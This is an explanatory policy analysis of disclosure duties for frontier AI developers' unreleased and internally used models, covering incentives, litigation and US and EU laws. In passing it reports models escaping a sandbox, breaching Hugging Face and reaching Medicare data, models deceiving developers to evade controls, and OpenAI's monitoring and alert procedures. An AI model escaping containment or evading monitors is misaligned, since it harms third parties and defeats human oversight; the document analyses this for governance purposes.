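The audit also has to be broad enough to cover such questions. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Such a review could cover whether the company missed its 30-day deadline for Mythos Preview, but would not cover whether that deadline was sensible.

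Audits could in principle also catch a quarterly report that leaves out a model. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They recommend that the leading developers aim in the near term for the second level, at which auditors would rely less on what companies tell them. The two levels above it are not yet feasible, so for now even a well-run audit could not guarantee that a company had disclosed every model it was using.

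## Why developers resist disclosing unreleased models on their own

A filing before internal use and a quarterly report on internal models both require a company to tell someone about an unreleased model. Greenblatt expected companies to resist disclosing this information when their rivals did not have to, but to resist less if the rule applied only when an internal model was far ahead of the public ones.

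In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine the risks to a company of publishing facts about the models its staff use. They argue for disclosure and think companies can limit most of the harm, so the risks they concede are probably real.

### What the company gives away

Disclosing a training run can help rivals estimate a model's launch date, because companies usually release a frontier model some months after they start training it. A rival can then bring its own launch forward, or sign customers to long contracts before they see anything better. The company's own customers may also put off buying. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on how a company divides its computing power could also reveal its research strategy. They suggest publishing some of this information after a short delay and the rest only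 in summary. A delay should work well for launch dates, which have little value to a rival after the launch.

It does less to protect research methods, which stay useful for longer. Many expensive experiments in AI fail. A company that learns that a rival's approach succeeded can skip part of the search, even without the details, and can point to that success when raising money from investors. Anthropic, for example, has said that staff who used Mythos Preview became about four times as productive on average. That figure gives other developers a reason to use their own models in the same way, even though it reveals no technique. A description of where in the training process a company uses its models would reveal more, so Charnock and colleagues would publish only broad categories such as coding or generating data.

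Developers usually treat their models' log-perplexity scores as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower scores are better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.7.

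That last range is useful to a rival because it suggests that further progress in pretraining will be worthwhile and roughly how much is needed. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. A rival could not directly place its own models on the same scale, however, because OpenAI took the measurements on its own private code and other companies train on different data.

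A company may also worry that disclosure will make its rivals speed up. If the leading developer reports that it has moved much of its computing power from serving customers to internal research, others may decide that AI-assisted research has started to work and hurry to catch up. The leader would lose some of its advantage, and everyone would have less time for safety work. But secrecy can also drive a race, because a company that doesn't know what its rivals have may assume the worst. News of a breakthrough would probably speed rivals up, but news that the leader had postponed a training run might let them slow down.

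Theft is a more direct danger. A thief can learn from notice of a training run roughly when the weights will exist and, if the notice names the data centre, where to find them. Still, foreign intelligence services hardly need a public filing to guess that Google or OpenAI is training something valuable. They would learn more from a description of the defences. Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models could also use such details to evade the systems that monitor them. Companies can describe their security in general terms without revealing these details. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, neither of which would show a thief how to get in.

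Anthropic has also had to consider the stock market since it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Eleven days later, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, cites a CNBC report that the shares rose about 9% that day.

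One day's price movement is weak evidence, and the essay contained plenty of other news. A delay might easily have sent the shares down instead. But the dates show why a company would want to control the timing of disclosure. A law requiring notice before training could have forced Anthropic, if it had planned a November run, to publish its forecasts for the model during or just before the share offering. Investors might have sued if those forecasts proved wrong. A company about to sell shares also takes a legal risk by staying silent when the information matters to investors.

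Finally, disclosure invites scrutiny. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company's earlier tests had missed them. It suspended access, built new tests and added monitoring before it let some staff use the model again. The AI blogger thezvi gave OpenAI credit for this but warned that a company that keeps patching one problem at a time risks disaster later. A rival that had the same problem but published nothing would have avoided that criticism.

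Charnock and colleagues accept that a company that discloses cannot fully avoid scrutiny, since even someone who reads the disclosure in confidence may find its practices alarming. For the public, scrutiny is much of the purpose of disclosure. Companies can fairly complain when only those that disclose are scrutinized, but this complaint applies specifically to unilateral disclosure.

Preparing the information also takes work, because the tests that best measure a model's ability to do AI research are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report the scores from these tests after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They doubt this would be very burdensome, because developers already run such tests when they release a model.

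### Why a common rule changes the calculation

These disadvantages could keep every company silent even if all of them would benefit from openness. As an illustration, suppose companies A and B each have an unreleased model. Each company loses 3 units by disclosing its own model, for the reasons above, and gains 4 by learning what the other discloses.

| | B stays silent | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
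| **A stays silent** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets −3 |
| **A discloses** | A gets −3, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a simple model, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to disclose an unreleased model. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by disclosing. If B discloses, A gets 4 by staying silent and 1 by disclosing. A is better off by 3 if it stays silent, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would get 1 if they both disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a law that requires both companies to disclose solves it.

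Now suppose that A is well ahead, so it learns less from B's disclosures and they are worth only 2 to it. Under a common rule, A loses 3 by disclosing and gains 2, a net loss of 1, while B still has a net gain of 1. A purely self-interested company should support a common rule when the information it receives is worth more than the information it gives up.

On this reasoning, companies will rarely volunteer the information, those behind will favour a common rule, and the leader will oppose the rule or try to narrow it. Exemptions will also cause trouble, because a company that the law does not reach can read its rivals' reports without writing any, which is the best position in the table. A national law leaves foreign developers in that position. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής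 της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

A company that already discloses is an exception. It loses the 3 with or without a law, so a law that forces its rivals to disclose gains it the full 4, or 2 if it is the leader. Such a company has a commercial reason to call for regulation even when it is ahead.

A government could also offer companies something in return for disclosing. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could exchange transparency about internal systems for access to energy and government help with security. In the example, help worth more than 1 would make the leader support the common rule, and help worth more than 3 would make it disclose alone. Confidential filing would reduce what a company loses by disclosing, but it would also stop the companies from learning anything about each other. The case for a confidential rule therefore has to rest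 on its value to the public.

Real companies care about more than these payoffs, but some of their behaviour fits. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new, more capable model to improve its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. This wait restricts use rather than requiring disclosure, and a short trial may simply be a sensible way to start. Even so, Anthropic is offering to do much less alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

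### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies can also fight disclosure in court. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, covering twelve topics. It applies to generative AI systems that are "publicly available to Californians for use" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), so it doesn't cover systems that developers keep purely for internal use. The suit still indicates what companies would argue against a law on unreleased models.

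One argument is that forced disclosure takes developers' property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and US law can treat a trade secret as property. Publishing a trade secret destroys its value as a secret. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI, in a motion of 16 January 2026, said the California law would "eviscerate" the protection of trade secrets. xAI also called the law too vague.

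The other main argument is that the law compels speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Courts are generally more tolerant of rules that make a business give customers plain facts about what it sells, so the argument depends largely on whether a training-data summary counts as that kind of information.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. xAI had the right to sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But the company also had to show that the specific information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret, and the judge found its argument on this point too abstract, according to PPC Land. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations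 and hypotheticals".

The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Judge Bernal as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but the company needed to show that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and by July 2026 the case was before the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief there on 22 July supporting transparency and asking the court to uphold the decision on the First Amendment claim.

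Both arguments might be stronger against a law that made companies publish facts about unreleased models. Part of California's definition of a trade secret is that it has value because others do not know it. The existence of a new model, or its planned launch date, fits that description well until the company announces it. A developer could also name the product and the rival that would benefit, which would make its claim far more specific than xAI's.

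The usual defence against the speech claim would be weaker for unreleased models. The Knight Institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products and services. A model that only employees use is not yet for sale, so a state would have to rely more on public safety than on informing customers. Such a law could still stand, but it would have to say clearly which facts a company must publish and let the company withhold real secrets. A requirement to report only to a regulator would be easier to defend.

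### What developers have asked for

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) outlines a law that would let companies remove trade secrets, confidential business information, and details that would endanger the public or the model's security from what they disclose. Companies would have to identify each omission briefly and justify it. A company could face civil penalties for serious violations but would have 30 days to correct a fault.

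The framework set its main deadlines at deployment. A company would have to confirm that it had put its safety framework into practice before deploying a frontier model, and publish a system card when it deployed the model. The text does not define deployment, which could include internal use, but Anthropic apparently meant release. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had long supported risk assessment requirements for "commercially released models".

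Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes exempting small developers and gives examples of possible thresholds, such as annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The exemption answers a common objection to disclosure laws, that paperwork a large company barely notices could take up much of a start-up's time. It would also let a small company read its larger rivals' reports without publishing any. The leading developers would probably accept this while a small company lacks the computing power to copy them, but they would object more if it was about to catch up.

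By November 2026 Anthropic's position had changed considerably. Amodei's essay proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That requirement alone would not oblige companies to show the assessments to anyone. The essay also proposes independent safety tests, government power to block a model, and outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access. Companies would also have to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News.

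The two-company example seems to predict that Anthropic would oppose such a rule if it is ahead. Amodei says the company has had a commercial lead and has sometimes given up much of it on principle. One possible reason Anthropic supports the rule anyway is that it puts more weight on safety than the companies in the example do. Another is that it already publishes Risk Reports and has already delayed a training run, so a law that made rivals do the same would burden it less than them.

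Openness can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, Anthropic asks them to tell those companies which of its practices attracted them. He says the companies then take much more interest in those practices. If disclosure helps a company hire, its cost in the example should be lower than 3. However, Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures.

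OpenAI has also called for common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Pachocki's November post had already proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor and understand their models better. The Vanguard USA could not name another developer that had agreed. OpenAI's existing policy on internal use is narrower. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has deployed externally, and covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around human oversight.

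None of this evidence shows developers openly opposing the disclosure of internal models. The best-documented resistance is xAI's suit, which concerns the training data of public products. Greenblatt only predicts that companies would resist, and Charnock and colleagues mostly infer the drawbacks from the kind of information that would be disclosed. A company that proposes requiring disclosure at release may dislike an earlier requirement, or it may simply have started with the system cards that the industry already publishes.

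The response to Amodei's essay doesn't show how developers would react to a duty to report their internal models. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted much more than Amodei proposed. Common Dreams reports that safety experts thought the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Others worry that any strict rule would slow the United States down.

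### When companies choose to speak

Companies often talk about unreleased models when they want to, which is the strongest reply to their case against disclosure. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview, which it never offered to the general public. In November it announced that it was delaying a model it had not started to pretrain. It gave rivals the planned starting month, the new one and the reason for the change, which is close to what Belfield wanted companies to report before training.

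In August 2026, OpenAI similarly disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also announced that it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Rivals could infer a delay from that announcement.

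The same announcement described some of OpenAI's defences. Its monitoring system examines a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes possible problems to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the work. OpenAI also disclosed that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The company evidently decided that publishing these details would not help attackers enough to matter.

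These examples suggest that publicly mentioning an unreleased model does not always do a company intolerable harm, but they do not show that the harm is small. In each case the company chose when to speak and what to reveal, and presumably expected to gain something. A dramatic test result attracts customers and investors. Even a warning can work as advertising, since a model that is dangerously good at hacking is probably good at many other things. In the numerical example, a company discloses alone when the benefits of doing so exceed 3. A legal duty would make the most difference when the benefits are smaller, perhaps because the model is useful only inside the company or because the news is bad.

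Companies sometimes publish bad news. OpenAI described its own model's failures in a July post and admitted to significant delays in its research in an August announcement. But the company decided when to tell people. It described the July failures after it had suspended access and built new safeguards, whereas the Australian public waited months to hear about the Medicare breach. A requirement to disclose by a set date would leave less room for such differences in timing.

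Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what its staff may say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the researchers warned the dismissals could discourage employees from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, every developer has legitimate secrets to protect, so employee leaks are a poor substitute for a rule about what the company must disclose.

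### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this respect it goes further than most proposals. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim. It doubts that anyone can yet argue for an AI model's safety as rigorously as engineers do for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

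The timing falls between the triggers that most proposals use. By the time of a large reinforcement learning run, the company has a pretrained model it can test, but staff may not yet be using it for practical work. The document would therefore often come before internal deployment, at a stage when OpenAI's models have already caused serious incidents.

According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary, the document should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it from other systems, and monitors it during training. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The company should also keep tamper-proof records of the model's activity so that investigators can later work out what happened.

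A member of another team then writes a dissenting report, criticizing the argument and assessing the risk separately. The team responsible for the training run has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. This partly addresses Redwood Research's worry that people who have to write a safety case will look only for reasons to call the model safe, although the critic and the leaders who can stop the run all work for the company.

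Outsiders get much less information. The safety case goes to internal oversight bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Auditors should have enough access to check the safety case's claims, but the summary does not specify whether they would come from outside the company. In the guidelines, OpenAI promises to disclose serious misalignment incidents publicly, including its findings and the changes it has made, but only after the investigation ends. It would notify affected third parties as soon as possible. The summary does not require OpenAI to publish the safety case or send it to a regulator before a run continues.

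OpenAI had started to use safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. It again names its own Safety Advisory Group and the board committee as the oversight bodies. In October it had said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, who might eventually provide an independent check.

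OpenAI's plan weakens the argument that developers can't produce a useful document so early, since the company is already writing one and accepting the delay. The plan does not address the objections about rivals, thieves or investors, because a document that stays inside the company creates few of those risks. A law requiring OpenAI to send its safety cases to someone outside the company would add little paperwork, and the dispute would be over who received them and how much the recipients could share.

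## What existing laws require before release

A US presidential order briefly required developers to report before training, and a California bill would have gone further, but neither is in force. Most of the remaining rules apply at release. The main exceptions are that developers must notify the European Commission early about very large models, and that laws in three US states require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

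### Two American attempts to start at training

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing powerful AI models or intended to. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government, but not the public, about current and planned training, how they protected the models' weights, and how the models performed in safety tests.

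The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Anyone who wilfully withholds such information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report each quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

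This proposal combined two triggers that people usually treat as alternatives. Companies would have reported on a fixed schedule, so none would have had to stop work until it had filed. But the reports would have covered upcoming work, so officials would usually have learned about a training run before it began. The proposal would have covered models meant only for internal use, because the duty depended on training rather than sale. A company could have planned and started a run between two reports, but only if it planned unusually late.

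President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never adopted the proposed rule, so no one could learn whether quarterly notice was useful.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed and give the state's attorney general the full text on request.

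The bill would also have required the developer, before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, to assess whether it could cause or help cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to take reasonable care to prevent that harm. This duty would have applied to internal deployment as well as release. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

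An earlier draft exempted a developer from most of the duties if it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, a judgment it could make before training. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing this "limited duty exemption". The change made sense because the developer's forecast would have decided whether the safeguards applied, and such forecasts are least reliable before there is a model to test.

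OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Developers who publish their models' weights feared liability for what strangers did with them. Anthropic's objection was the only one of the three about timing. It at first opposed letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, but later concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

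Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises his reason as the burden on developers. In his veto message, Newsom also argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not specifically reject duties that apply before training. He then convened an expert group whose recommendations helped shape SB 53, the much milder law California passed a year later.

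CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills, finds that across the country the strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. This pattern puts a duty to disclose before training at a disadvantage, because few companies publish anything at that stage.

### The European Union's two-week notice

Of the laws now in force, Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice before training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU, if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning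 that it will, whichever comes first.

A company usually learns this early because it has to reserve the computing power. If it commits on 1 March to a run starting on 1 May, its notice is due by 15 March, 47 days before training. If it decides only on 25 April, its notice is due by 9 May, eight days after the run begins. The deadline depends on when the company knows its own plans, so the duty does not guarantee notice before training.

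The notice covers much less than Belfield's list of what companies could report before a training run. The provider must show that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that it nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The provider does not have to describe who will use the model internally or what the model will have access to. Dastra, a compliance software company, says the maximum fine for failing to notify is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

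More detailed information comes later, under the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must complete a safety framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each model by the time they place it on the market. The report covers the model's capabilities, the risks the company assessed, its safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In some cases, the company can send an interim version and complete the report up to 15 business days later.

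Under the Code's reporting schedule, officials would therefore get a general description of the company's precautions fairly early, but an assessment of the particular model only around release. The Code has no penalties of its own, though a company that ignores it still has to comply with the Act another way.

### Whether the AI Act covers models used only in-house

These duties all apply to providers, so a company that never places a model on the market may have none. The law firm Freshfields explains that under Article 3(9), a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Selling access to a model clearly counts, but letting the company's own engineers use it might not.

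The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to some internal uses. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a model used internally counts if its work is essential to a product or service the company provides to outsiders, or if that work affects the rights of people in the EU. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives two examples. A financial company whose staff use a model to recommend investments counts as a provider, even though clients never use the model themselves, because the model is essential to the service and affects its results. A company does not count as a provider if its model only helps employees draft internal reports.

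A frontier developer's research model falls between these examples. Anthropic's staff, for instance, wrote code with the unreleased Model 2. If some of that code went into a commercial product, a regulator could argue that the model was essential to it. Anthropic could reply that its engineers would have written the product anyway, with an older model or by hand. This reply becomes less convincing as a company hands more of its work to AI models.

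The test based on people's rights gives little advance warning. A company that uses an internal model to screen job applicants in the EU knows from the start that the model affects their rights. But if a model breaks out of a test environment and reads Europeans' personal data on someone else's server, the company finds out only afterwards. The breach might be a good reason for the Act to apply, but it could not have prompted the company to file a notice months earlier.

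The Act distinguishes models from AI systems. An AI system, such as a coding assistant, is a model together with the software that makes it usable. For systems, the Act covers both placing on the market and "putting into service", which includes the developer's own use. For general-purpose models, it refers only to placing on the market. In a legal memo, Apollo Research therefore finds a good case that the Act applies to a system once a company deploys it internally, or once people in the EU use its output, but considers the case for models less certain.

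Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a company's model as placed on the market when the company sells a system containing it, even if the company never offers the model separately. Bird & Bird call this a legal fiction. It covers the model behind a commercial chatbot, but not a model that the company keeps in-house along with every system built on it.

Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Apollo Research reads this as covering everything before deployment of any kind, including pretraining and post-training. But Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, and that providers' obligations last throughout it.

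These positions can be reconciled if a company's duties depend on its plans for the model. A company that trains a model to sell would have duties from the start of pretraining, while one that trains an exploratory model it never intends to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might have none. But a company can change its plans, and outsiders cannot observe them.

Andrš raised the question again in September 2026 because of the Hugging Face break-in, and warned companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover a model they keep in-house. The warning seems right. The case for coverage is reasonably good when an internal model helps run or build a product sold in Europe, and weak for a research model used only by staff in the United States. The guidelines express the Commission's view, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

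### What California requires for internal use

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, refers directly to internal use. The law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

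Such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists two requirements that concern internal use. Under paragraph (a)(4), the framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Under (a)(10), it must cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

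SB 53 treats the start of extensive internal use as a time for the company to review its own precautions, but does not require it to tell anyone the result then. The company's framework describes a procedure that may apply to many models, and the law does not define "extensively".

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing.

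Mythos Preview went into wide internal use on 24 February 2026. If summaries were due at the end of each calendar quarter, the office would have received one by 31 March, 35 days later. If staff had started using the model the day after a quarterly summary, the office might have waited three months. The office also receives only a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has not assessed a model apparently has nothing to send. The company's framework, which it writes itself, may require it to make the assessment.

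Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, which are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models, but amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, which resembles the transparency law it had proposed in July 2025.

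Public disclosure still depends on release. SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put this information in a system card. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so internal use does not count. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count either.

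That exception matters for early access. Some customers could use Mythos Preview before Anthropic published its system card. Under SB 53, the report was already due if those customers were mainly using the model for their own work, but not if they were mainly evaluating it for Anthropic, which would not count as deployment. A customer trying a new model on its own software may well be doing both, and SB 53 includes no method for determining which purpose is primary.

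Only the attorney general can sue over violations of these duties, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish one faces no fine under SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated replacement in March 2026. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including the definition of "deploy", the framework duties on internal use and the quarterly summaries.

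The Act is stricter than California's law in a few ways. A developer that wants to send its summaries on a different schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which administers the Act. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas the corresponding clause in California's law mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

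Under section 1428, New York also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement can apply before training, but the company does not have to mention any model in the statement. It must list only its names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and renew the statement every two years or after a material change. The penalty is $1,000 a day.

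Even so, the section shows that a state legislature was willing to make a filing a condition of developing a frontier model. Section 1429 lets the office consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so it might try to require a notice for each new internal model without waiting for the legislature. A developer would probably argue in court that such a rule exceeded what the legislature had authorised.

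Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It too requires confidential summaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, they are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the state's emergency management agency accepts. The engrossed bill, which preceded the enacted text, defines deployment as California does, except for one word, and sets the same penalties as New York. It also requires a yearly registration statement from January 2027.

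Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit, which large developers must pay for from 1 January 2028 and which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section that contains both the framework and the internal-use summaries, and can read the company's published documents in unredacted form. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

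An auditor could therefore discover that a company had used a model extensively without the review promised in its framework, but the discovery might come a year later. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework also has no clear duty to judge whether the framework was any good.

### Which incidents companies must report

All three states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", including those during internal use. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

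The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or bodily injury caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in reported damage, so it could qualify as a critical safety incident only under the clause on deception. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but a model can escape a sandbox through a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that the breach, the most severe incident in the company's history, did not meet the definition. The Medicare access would probably fit it even less well.

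This was partly the legislature's choice. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. A broader definition would have produced many more reports, some of them trivial, but it would also have covered warning signs such as the models' escape to the open internet in May.

If the Medicare access had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it well before it emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The company had recorded the access by 12 August, so California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. OpenAI's explanation that it was still validating the facts would be easier to defend under California's SB 53, which does not define "discover", as the legal publisher Mondaq pointed out in January 2026. New York and Illinois count from the point of reasonable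 belief. All three states let a company amend its report later.

### What is known about compliance

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework or issued a system card on the day it releases a model, but only the company and a few officials know whether the internal-use summaries exist, which models they cover and how thorough they are.

When the duties began in January 2026, California's emergency office had no official reporting system and gave companies contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq. Its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, but the law requires it to cover only critical safety incidents, with companies' names removed. New York's first report, due a year later, can include anything that state's office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could describe in general terms what the summaries contain.

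*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), examines SB 53 a year after it became law. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and describe their own precautions and public bodies check the claims. Its recommendations suggest that much of that checking still has to be built. California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, and it needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. The report also recommends that the state ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It offers guidance on putting the law into practice and does not measure whether companies have obeyed it.

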